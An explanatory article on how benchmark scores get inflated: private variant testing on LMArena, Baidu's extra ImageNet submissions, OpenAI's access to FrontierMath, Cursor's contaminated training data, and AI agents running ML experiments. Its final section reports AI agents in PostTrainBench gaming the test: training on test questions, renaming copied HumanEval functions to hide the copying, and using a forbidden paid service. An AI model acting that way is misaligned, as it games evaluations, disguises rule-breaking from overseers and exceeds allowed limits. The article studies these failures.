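The argument over the study's best-known figure centred on the choice of spread. Singh and colleagues had simulated a company that tests more and more variants and keeps the best. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena says they showed a gain of 100 points from 20 variants, and objects that they got it by picking an arbitrary spread. The revised paper puts the gain from 20 variants at about 50 points, although a summary box still mentions 100 points from only ten.

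LMArena was right that the spread in ratings determines the result. Picking the best of 20 variants gains 50 points only if their measured ratings have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, the noise is only 6.3 points, so nearly 95% of the winner's lead would reflect a real difference between the variants. With the same number of votes, luck would account for a smaller share of a larger simulated gain.

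The two sides hardly disagree about how much luck alone inflates the best rating. In LMArena's simulation of 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each, the best rating was about 11 points too high. Singh and colleagues calculate 18 points, but they use the √(2 ln N) approximation, which overestimates the effect. Using the exact average maximum of 50 normal draws would give 14.

Cohere also tried the experiment on the real leaderboard in March 2025, entering the same small image model twice without telling LMArena that the two were copies. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other developers' entries between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. LMArena cited the overlapping intervals as evidence that nothing was wrong. But a developer who entered two copies and kept the better rating would gain about six points on average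 from noise alone.

Cohere then entered two versions of a larger image model, both of which had done well in its own tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The difference is a little more than two standard errors, so voters probably liked one version more than the other, though one pair is weak evidence of the spread among Meta's 27.

The rating boost from lucky private votes also shrinks as the public votes. Suppose the winning variant's rating is 18 points too high after 1,200 private votes. If LMArena pools those with later votes, the excess falls to about 4.5 points after another 3,600. Counting only votes cast after the variant was chosen would remove the excess immediately. At the time of the study, however, LMArena announced a rating once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. With 1,200 private votes and 800 new ones, about 11 of the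 18 points would remain on the day of the announcement, when a new model gets most of its publicity.

### More battles and more data

Private testing gives a developer prompts as well as ratings. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena also chose some models more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles on their busiest days, compared with 3.3% for a Reka model on its busiest day. These maximums exaggerate the inequality, because the OpenAI figure comes from only 100 battles on one day in February 2025, and a company with many models has more chances to record an unusually high day. The estimated totals are more informative. OpenAI had received 20.4% of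 all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined.

LMArena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way. Its software also reweights the votes so that uneven sampling does not bias the ratings. Even with this correction, a company whose model appears more often receives more prompts and a more precise rating.

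Reweighting cannot replace battles that never took place, which matters when Arena retires a model. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although Arena publicly listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts was also changing, with Russian prompts, for example, growing from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but retired too early keeps a rating based mostly on English. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues changed the final ranking by retiring one model halfway through. They chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that such errors can happen, but not how common they were.

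The share of models retired was 89% for open-source models, 88% for those with downloadable weights but more restrictive licences, and 80% for proprietary ones. This gap is fairly small, so much of the disparity in data must have other causes.

To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same amount of training, varying the share of the data that came from Arena. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o comparing their answers to those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

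| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. If human voters behaved like the judge, that gain would be worth about 200 rating points, many times more than luck would add when choosing the best of 27 variants. But no humans voted in this experiment, as LMArena pointed out. ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but that correlation may not hold once developers train specifically on Arena prompts.

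The result is still plausible, because Arena users submit some of the same prompts repeatedly. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month. The prompts also lean noticeably towards puzzles, mathematics and programming. A released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Training on more Arena data did not improve MMLU scores, so it seems to have taught the models to handle this kind of conversation without making them more knowledgeable.

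### Pleasing the voters

A variant can also win because voters really prefer its answers. This advantage does not fade as votes accumulate, and whether it counts as inflation depends on what a reader takes the rating to measure. The rating accurately predicts how Arena's visitors will vote next month, but it may be a poor guide for a company that wants software to summarise contracts.

LMArena welcomed this kind of selection, calling private testing that helps models fit the preferences of millions of people "a positive thing", according to the technology news site The Decoder. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This defence is reasonable if votes follow quality. However, voters also respond to presentation, and bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well. A company that compares 27 variants can discover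 which presentation wins votes, even if nobody set out to flatter voters.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and came second on the leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that the public could not download. In its launch announcement, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, Meta attributed the 1,417-point rating to "an experimental chat version" of the model. Meta had disclosed that the ranked version differed from the released one, but in wording that readers could easily miss.

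LMArena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In its statement, which Willison also quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In these battles, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

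Two different models placed second and 32nd, so the drop does not measure how much Meta gained from lucky votes. More votes would not have solved the problem. Arena users apparently liked the experimental version, so it might have kept its high rating indefinitely, and that rating would still have been a poor guide to the model they could use.

Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 benchmark "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder covered the interview in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was unhappy with Meta's management by then, but his account agrees with what LMArena had already established about Maverick.

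### LMArena's reply and the revised paper

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the end of that month. LMArena replied that it had never given the large companies special treatment. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many public and private variants as Arena had room for. It also said that large laboratories tested more models because they built more, and that Cohere itself had tested nine, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

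An opportunity that is formally open to everyone may still benefit mainly those who know about it. Singh and colleagues say they learned that some developers were testing several variants only after asking Arena about something else in November 2024. They did not find out who else knew, and universities may have had no private models on Arena because they had no variants to test. The public evidence that private testing was very unequal is stronger than the evidence that Arena kept it from some developers.

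LMArena also said that it published ratings only for publicly available models, and that this rule kept developers from simply reporting their highest score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that this missed the point. A company that tests 27 variants and releases only the one with the highest rating follows the rule, but the published rating is still the highest of the 27. Willison asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all of their ratings.

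Some of the other objections were about definitions. LMArena complained that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, when LMArena's own figure was 40.9%. The lower figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, which anyone can download under the developer's conditions. Singh and colleagues classed these separately as "open-weight", a common distinction, but one that changes the percentage a lot.

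The researchers responded mostly by revising the paper. LMArena had criticised the lack of confidence intervals in the results for Cohere's models, so they added them. They also changed the abstract to say that the 112% gain was on ArenaHard, not Arena as a whole. In a new appendix, they consider identical and different variants separately. They accept that the effect of luck disappears with enough votes, but argue that a real company's variants always differ, so choosing the best one still gives an advantage.

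That is true, but in the second case the company has also found a better model, at least by the voters' standards. The remaining objection concerns fairness between developers. Suppose one laboratory has slightly weaker models on average but is allowed to test 27 of them, while a rival enters only one. The first laboratory may well rank higher, and a reader would conclude that it builds better models. Sara Hooker, a co-author and then vice-president of research at Cohere, put the criticism more strongly, telling BetaKit that the leaderboard showed "a clear pattern of unreliability in rankings". The paper shows how rankings can go wrong and that some developers had more opportunity to exploit this than others, but it does not include the private ratings that would show how many places any company gained.

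### Private testing under the 2026 rules

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the ratings of all tested variants, cap their number, disclose how many each company had tried, and set clear rules for retiring models. In its reply, LMArena promised to list retired models and to state plainly that anyone could test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena also planned to mark the model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release.

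The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, goes further in some respects. Any model that Arena tested anonymously before release now gets a "preliminary" rating until enough new votes come in, regardless of how many variants its developer tried. The rules do not specify how many votes are enough, or whether the private votes count toward the final rating. If they do count, new votes reduce the inflation from choosing the highest-scoring variant but do not eliminate it.

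The Maverick episode had a clearer effect on Arena's rules. A developer may launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before releasing it elsewhere, but must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version. Developers can still tailor a model somewhat, because they may choose its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or keep the result private.

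Developers keep most of the freedom they had in 2025 to test models before release. Arena lets them test several variants "subject to our system's constraints" and states no maximum. It collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant, usually more, then sends the developer the results privately and removes the variant. The developer can also withdraw a variant early. Arena shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models.

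Arena has become a large business. In September 2025 it introduced a paid service that gives laboratories and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' feedback, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October investors put in $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

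Arena calls itself the neutral third party that the industry needs, but some of the laboratories it ranks are potential customers. No public evidence shows that paying customers receive better ratings, and a leaderboard that voters stopped trusting would soon lose its commercial value. Still, a developer can learn much more about which answers win votes, and why, from paid analysis than from a single rating. The rules do not require Arena or its customers to publish how many variants they tested, so readers cannot work out how much of a new model's lead to discount.

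## Privileged access to test sets

Arena's rules on private testing apply, at least formally, to every developer. On some other benchmarks, one developer has had more access to the test than its rivals, either because it broke the rules or because it paid for the benchmark.

The mildest privilege is extra queries. A developer that can score more models than its rivals can keep whichever one scored highest by chance, or use the scores to guide the next design. Under some scoring rules, queries can also reveal the correct labels. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) shows this for log loss, which penalises contestants more heavily the lower the probability they gave to the correct label. The attacker changes the prediction for one example, giving each possible label a different probability, and can tell from the change in the score which label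 is correct. Whitehill used this method on small batches of examples in the first stage of a Kaggle contest on cancer screening, reached a perfect score and ranked fourth of 848 contestants.

A developer who can see a benchmark's questions can write or buy practice problems that closely resemble them, and can pay experts to solve the originals. If it also has the answers, it can score its models as often as it likes, with no organiser to count the attempts, and could train on the answers. A company that owns or funds the benchmark often gets both the questions and the answers, and can also get a say in who else may see the test and when the public learns of the arrangement.

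### Baidu's two hundred submissions

In May 2015 a team at the Chinese internet company Baidu claimed the best result yet on ImageNet. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) described a system that averaged the outputs of six networks trained on a purpose-built supercomputer. With five guesses allowed per picture, its error rate was 4.58%, against 4.82% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft earlier that year.

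ImageNet's organisers kept the test labels on a server and let each participant submit twice a week. On 2 June, ImageNet (2015) announced that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit allowed a team about 48 submissions over the whole period.

The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked it not to use the server or enter the competition for 12 months, because any new Baidu entry might build on what the team had learned from the test. Ren Wu apologised on the team's behalf for exceeding the weekly limit, without mentioning the 30 accounts, and added a note to the paper.

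The organisers named two ways the extra submissions could have helped. One is picking the luckiest of many similar models. ImageNet's hidden test set has 100,000 pictures, so at an error rate of 4.58% the standard error is 0.066 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good models with independent errors would beat the average by about 0.18 points, and the best of 48 by about 0.15, so breaking the limit would have gained only 0.03 points. Even these figures are probably too high, because variants of one system mostly make the same mistakes. If any two variants had different results (one right, one wrong) on only 2% of the pictures, the best of 200 would beat the average by about 0.09 points.

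A team can gain more by using test scores to decide what to build next. Suppose the team made its 200 submissions in ten rounds of 20, starting each round from the best variant of the previous one, and every variant changed the outcome on 0.5% of the pictures without being better in general. The best variant in each round would gain about 0.04 points by luck, which adds up to about 0.4 points over ten rounds, more than the 0.24-point lead over Google. These assumptions are harsh, since the team had 50,000 validation pictures to guide its choices and presumably made some real improvements. Misuse of the test server could therefore explain the lead over Google, but only a small part of the 2.1 points by which Baidu beat the winner of the 2014 competition.

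### The pet adoption contest

Kaggle ranks contestants on private scores, which defeats this kind of hill climbing but does not help if a contestant can find the answers elsewhere. In 2019 the pet adoption website PetFinder.my ran a Kaggle competition to predict how quickly animals would find homes. According to Vice, a team called BestPetting scored 0.912 out of 1.0 and won the $10,000 top prize.

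Nine months later Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had come sixth, found that the winning team had obtained the test data, probably by scraping it from Kaggle or from PetFinder.my. Minixhofer discovered this while helping to build the winning solutions into PetFinder.my, which describes Minixhofer as a self-taught programmer, just out of school, who had volunteered to write AI software for the site.

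The near-perfect score had been public for nine months by then, but it was not enough evidence to expose the team. Minixhofer could inspect the winning program, which outsiders can seldom do with a commercial language model.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch kept the problems unpublished, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%. The public did not learn until then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

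The arrangement drew wide attention in January, after a contractor complained online that contributing mathematicians had not known about it. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on the problems. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and most believed that only Epoch would use the problems, according to The Decoder.

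Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the questions and the solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. But the agreement had never barred Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch conceded that it should have told them more systematically.

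Besiroglu had pointed to the holdout set as a way to verify OpenAI's results independently. But Epoch clarified that it was still "finalizing" the set of 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions, though not the solutions. Nobody had yet used the set to check the score OpenAI announced in December.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems, but a developer can keep such a promise and still use the problems as a validation set. OpenAI denied that FrontierMath had guided o3's development, but it had an opportunity to use the problems this way that its rivals lacked.

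### Two scores for o3

Suspicion grew when Epoch tested the public version of o3. On 18 April 2025 it published a score of about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports. The 15-point gap between this and OpenAI's reported score is about four standard errors, too large to be due to chance in the choice of problems.

The gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's is still poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. Gülen (2025) points out that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the score above 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do much more computation on each question. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests two further explanations. OpenAI may have used more powerful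 software around the model, and it tested on an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

The holdout set offers a more direct check, because a model that had benefited from the answers should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. By 2026 Epoch had divided the benchmark into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give these results for OpenAI's models:

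| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI has solutions | Solved, solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (at least once in two runs) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result, and neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. But the test is weak, because the 10-point difference on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The true effect of access could be anything from slightly negative to about 25 points.

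On Tier 4, the models did twice as well on the held-out problems as on the problems whose solutions the company had. Access to those solutions is unlikely to have lowered the models' scores, so the held-out problems may be easier, in which case the comparison could hide a real benefit from access. Epoch could check this by comparing scores on the two sets for models from companies that never had the solutions. If those models show the same gap, the held-out problems are easier.

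### FrontierMath in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Errors in the official answers can also help to detect a leak. A model that solves a problem itself will seldom arrive at the same wrong answer. If a model often gave the wrong official answers, mainly on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, it would almost certainly have learned them. The old runs may contain enough data to test this.

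The harder tier has since lost most of its use for comparing leading models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4. The software company Vellum reproduces OpenAI's full table, which lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%. Of the 41 unpublished problems left in the tier, GPT-6 Astra missed one and Fable 5.1 missed five. On 12 September, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no model had previously solved, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated.

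Access to solutions cannot explain much of that score. Epoch removed seven problems from Tier 4, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remain. Unless OpenAI's access has widened, GPT-6 Astra missed at most one of the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. Fable 5.1 came close to the same score without any such access. The final scores don't show whether access helped OpenAI get there sooner.

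Epoch has changed how it handles sponsors. It now discloses on its benchmark pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. A grant from Schmidt Sciences funded a later benchmark of unsolved problems, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check solutions to those problems, and promises to offer that access on uniform terms and never exclusively.

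### Cursor's own code in the training data

A company that builds both a model and a benchmark can give itself privileged access by accident. Cursor makes a programming tool with AI agents and runs CursorBench, a private test for such agents. To create a task, Cursor traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, then uses the request as the question and the code as the reference answer. Many tasks come from Cursor's internal codebase, which lowers the risk that other companies' models have trained on them.

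That precaution failed for Grok 4.5, which Cursor helped to train and released with SpaceXAI in July 2026. In a footnote to its announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor called the exact impact "unclear" and left the CursorBench score out of the announcement. It said it had removed the data for future models and was preparing a larger update to the benchmark.

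The snapshot may have contained the reference answers to any tasks whose code Cursor had finished by then. It could also have helped with newer tasks, since a programmer who already knows a codebase works faster in it. Cursor could estimate the first effect by comparing Grok 4.5's results on tasks from before and after the snapshot, using other models' results to check whether the two groups differ in difficulty. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the tasks.

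Removing the snapshot still leaves rivals at a disadvantage. Grok 4.5 also trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it recording how developers and agents work together, and Epoch AI describes CursorBench's tasks as coming from real Cursor sessions. Only Cursor and its partners can train toward the test this way on such a scale. This training may suit Cursor's customers, but it makes the scores less reliable for anyone choosing a model to use with other software.

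IDC (2026) notes that SpaceX controlled both Cursor and Grok by September. Cursor has since reported that another joint model, Grok 4.7, scored 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1. The owner of the test is again scoring its own model, and readers have to trust that it excluded the right data this time.

### Rules for holding a test set

A cap on submissions works only if the organiser can tell who is behind each account. ImageNet's limit failed for more than five months because each new account got its own allowance. Caps also don't restrict a developer that has its own copy of the questions and answers, as OpenAI does for most of FrontierMath.

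A private holdout does cover that case, but it needs to be large and randomly chosen. In a set of 20 problems, each one is worth five percentage points. Testing also makes the holdout less secret when the organiser has to send the questions to a model's developer, as happened with GSM1k. Epoch avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2 by running it on another company's servers, which was possible because anyone can download the model. Hiding only the solutions was reasonable protection while hardly anyone could solve the problems. Now that models solve nearly all of Tier 4, a developer with the questions can get most of the answers from its own model.

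Third-party testing stops developers from grading their own models, but someone still has to choose the test conditions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark. In the trade magazine *R&D World*, Buntz (2026) reports that the model scored only 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, and almost perfectly with a specially built adapter. Either score may matter to a buyer, depending on whether they can build such an adapter for their own work.

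Evaluators also need money, and one that relies on payments from developers has a reason to keep them happy. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 and gave Epoch computing credits. Epoch says it did not sign a non-disclosure agreement and kept full editorial independence. It published Grok 4's Tier 4 result even though the score was only 2%, which is reassuring about this case.

From a disclosure of funding and access, readers learn that a score may be too high, but not by how much. Epoch's separate results for shared and held-out problems are therefore more useful than its funding notice, even with their wide margins of error. Disclosure also has to come before contributors do the work. Once the mathematicians had written FrontierMath's problems, they could no longer decline to work for OpenAI's benefit.

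Epoch's more recent approach is to use questions with no known answers, so no sponsor can see the solutions in advance. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports the first trial, which gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

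Such a test can hardly rank the models that scored zero. Adamczewski and Bloom also accept that a fixed budget and a published harness don't rule out contamination, since part of a solution may already exist in the literature. Because the questions are public, a company could also spend millions of dollars solving one in private, train its next model on the proof, and have that model reproduce it for under $300. The proof would be a real mathematical result, but the score would overstate what the model can do on that budget.

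## When AI agents run the search

The AI systems in the Erdős trial were trying to solve a benchmark's problems. Other AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them write and run code, do the work of the researchers who use benchmarks. They propose a model, train it, read its score and choose what to try next. OpenAI has already had one model do this to post-train another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

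Agents can run far more trials than people do. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a script of this kind running for two days, and it completed more than 700 experiments. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIRA2* that when each trial involves hours of training, an agent that waits for every result before continuing may complete only 1 to 20 a day. Eight GPUs working in parallel can complete about eight times as many. Agents also have more freedom than a neural architecture search program, which picks designs from a fixed set. An agent can change anything it can program, including the training data and sometimes the code that calculates its score.

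### One run from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise a small base model's score on a benchmark. The researchers published the log of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma 3 4B for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

The agent first scored the untrained model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. It then searched the web for programming exercises, wrote a training script, and added a filter to remove exercises that matched HumanEval's. The first training run used 203,178 examples and was 38% complete when it hit a time limit after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. Scoring then failed because a configuration file was missing. The agent downloaded the file and scored the model again, and the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With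 48 minutes left, the agent trained on 30,000 examples, reached 37.3% and submitted the result. The agent's own model cost $4.62 to run.

A human engineer might have taken much the same steps. But the agent was guided by scores on 150 of the 164 problems that would determine its final score, so this run had no real separation between validation and testing. The agent had only two of those guiding scores to react to, though, so it could hardly have gained much by luck.

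More systematic agents keep every attempt and choose which one to develop. *MLE-World* (2026) describes the best known of these, AIDE. It drafts a few programs, each of which trains a model and prints a validation score. If a program crashes, AIDE tries to repair it. Otherwise it takes the program with the best score so far and makes one change to it. When time runs out, it submits the program with the highest validation score. More elaborate searches don't necessarily do better. On the 18 research tasks in *FML-bench* (2026), a simple agent that always built on its best result nearly matched the best agent that explored several branches.

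### What better selection would gain on MLE-bench

MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions, with the human leaderboards for comparison. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran the agent AIDE and several variants on 22 of these competitions. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU, and earned a medal if its test score would have ranked high enough among the human entries. As AIDE's search went on, the scores it calculated by cross-validation on the training data kept rising, while its medal rate on the test data levelled off and then fell slightly.

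To measure the effect of this mismatch, the researchers gave the agents test scores in place of validation scores. Medal rates rose by 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points, depending on the search method, when test scores guided both the search and the final choice of model, and by 9 to 13 points when they guided only the final choice. Changing only the final choice thus produced the whole gain for the two methods that explored more widely and more than 60% of it for the two greedy methods, which means the agents had often already built a better model than the one they submitted.

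These figures are upper limits on what better selection could achieve, and they don't measure overfitting alone. The highest of many test scores is partly due to luck, so some of the extra medals would disappear on fresh data. An unbiased but noisy validation score would also sometimes favour the wrong model. Toledo and colleagues tried a more practical remedy: they took the three models with the highest validation scores and counted whichever did best on the test. This raised performance by about 10%, though it still uses the test set to choose among the three.

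### Noise in the agents' own scoring

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, suspected that the agents' scoring was at fault. In AIDE's loop, each program decides how to split the data and calculates its own validation score. A program can therefore score higher than the others because of an easy split or a bug. Some bugs produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data, and every later step then built on a worthless program.

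AIRA2 fixed one split of the labelled data in advance. Agents trained on 80% of the data, and a separate program scored their models on another 10% whose labels the agents could not see. The search did not use the last 10%, which served only to choose the final model. AIRA2 compared agents with and without this setup on 30 MLE-bench competitions, using their average percentile rank among the human entries, where 100 would mean first place every time.

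| Scoring method | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own models | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed split with hidden labels | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With fixed scoring, agents kept improving for three days. The team also got similar results whether it chose the final model by its score on the 10% used during the search or on the untouched 10%. If the agents had overfitted to the data used during the search, choosing by that score should have given clearly worse results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent scoring, rather than agents memorising their validation data, caused the decline in earlier work.

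This seems right, and it means that reusing one validation set can be safer than drawing a new one each time, because an unusually easy or hard set then affects every model's score and distorts comparisons less. For two models that are each about 90% accurate, the difference between their scores on separate random sets of 1,000 examples has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. On a shared set of the same size, the standard error is only 0.7 points if exactly one of the models is right on 5% of the examples. However, the comparison in the table changed several things at once, and the researchers do not rule out real overfitting in longer searches.

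The two studies also suggest how much an agent's memory matters. Toledo and colleagues removed the running summary of earlier designs and scores that AIDE gives its language model, and the medal rate hardly changed. Hambardzumyan and colleagues had their agents start from scratch after every submission, and performance stalled at 65.2 after 72 hours, compared with 76.0 for the full system. Apparently the agents benefited more from inheriting good code than from a record of old scores. However, they can also inherit code that was selected partly because of a lucky score.

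A fixed split offers no protection if developers let agents use the real test set. Anyone can run MLE-bench's grading code on their own machine. In early 2026 its maintainers moved two entries to a separate list because the developers had disclosed that test results influenced the search. Another agent initially kept its place on the main leaderboard, although its developers said that it stopped as soon as the test grader awarded a medal.

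### Training models for a given test

PostTrainBench pairs four base models with seven benchmarks, and the strongest agents attempted all 28 combinations three times. An agent may use any data and training method it finds, but it may not train on the benchmark's test questions, alter the scoring code or submit a different model. A language model judge inspects each run's code and data, and any run it flags receives the untrained model's score.

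The best agent in the March 2026 paper was Claude Opus 4.6, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The companies' own assistants, built on the same base models, averaged 51.1%. The table shows the results for each benchmark, averaged over the four base models.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with worked examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Companies' own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
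| GSM8K | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| GPQA | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HealthBench, easy part (medical advice) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt largely fix that. Outside BFCL, the agent's ten hours of training raised scores about as much as the examples did. In the paper's weighted average, the agent's five-point lead over the untrained models with examples comes entirely from BFCL.

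On BFCL, some agents beat the companies' engineers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%, though Google was building a general assistant and the agent was training for one test. This agent's BFCL results also call for caution because the benchmark's questions are online in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them. The judge caught this with three of the four base models. It presumably cleared the 89% run, but it could have missed the same problem there.

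In a later group of runs, the judge raised 23 flags against five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied HumanEval problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. It also looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training examples aimed at those failures. The judge counted this as contamination because those questions were the test, although an engineer who did the same with a validation set would call it error analysis.

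The best agent also had the most flags, so Rank and colleagues see a link between ability and rule-breaking. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, at 21.6%, and had no flags. Some violations may have happened simply because a rule was no longer in the limited text the model can process at once. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules barred it from generating training data with OpenAI's paid service. At about hour seven, after several failed attempts, it used the service to do this. The researchers think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's available text by then.

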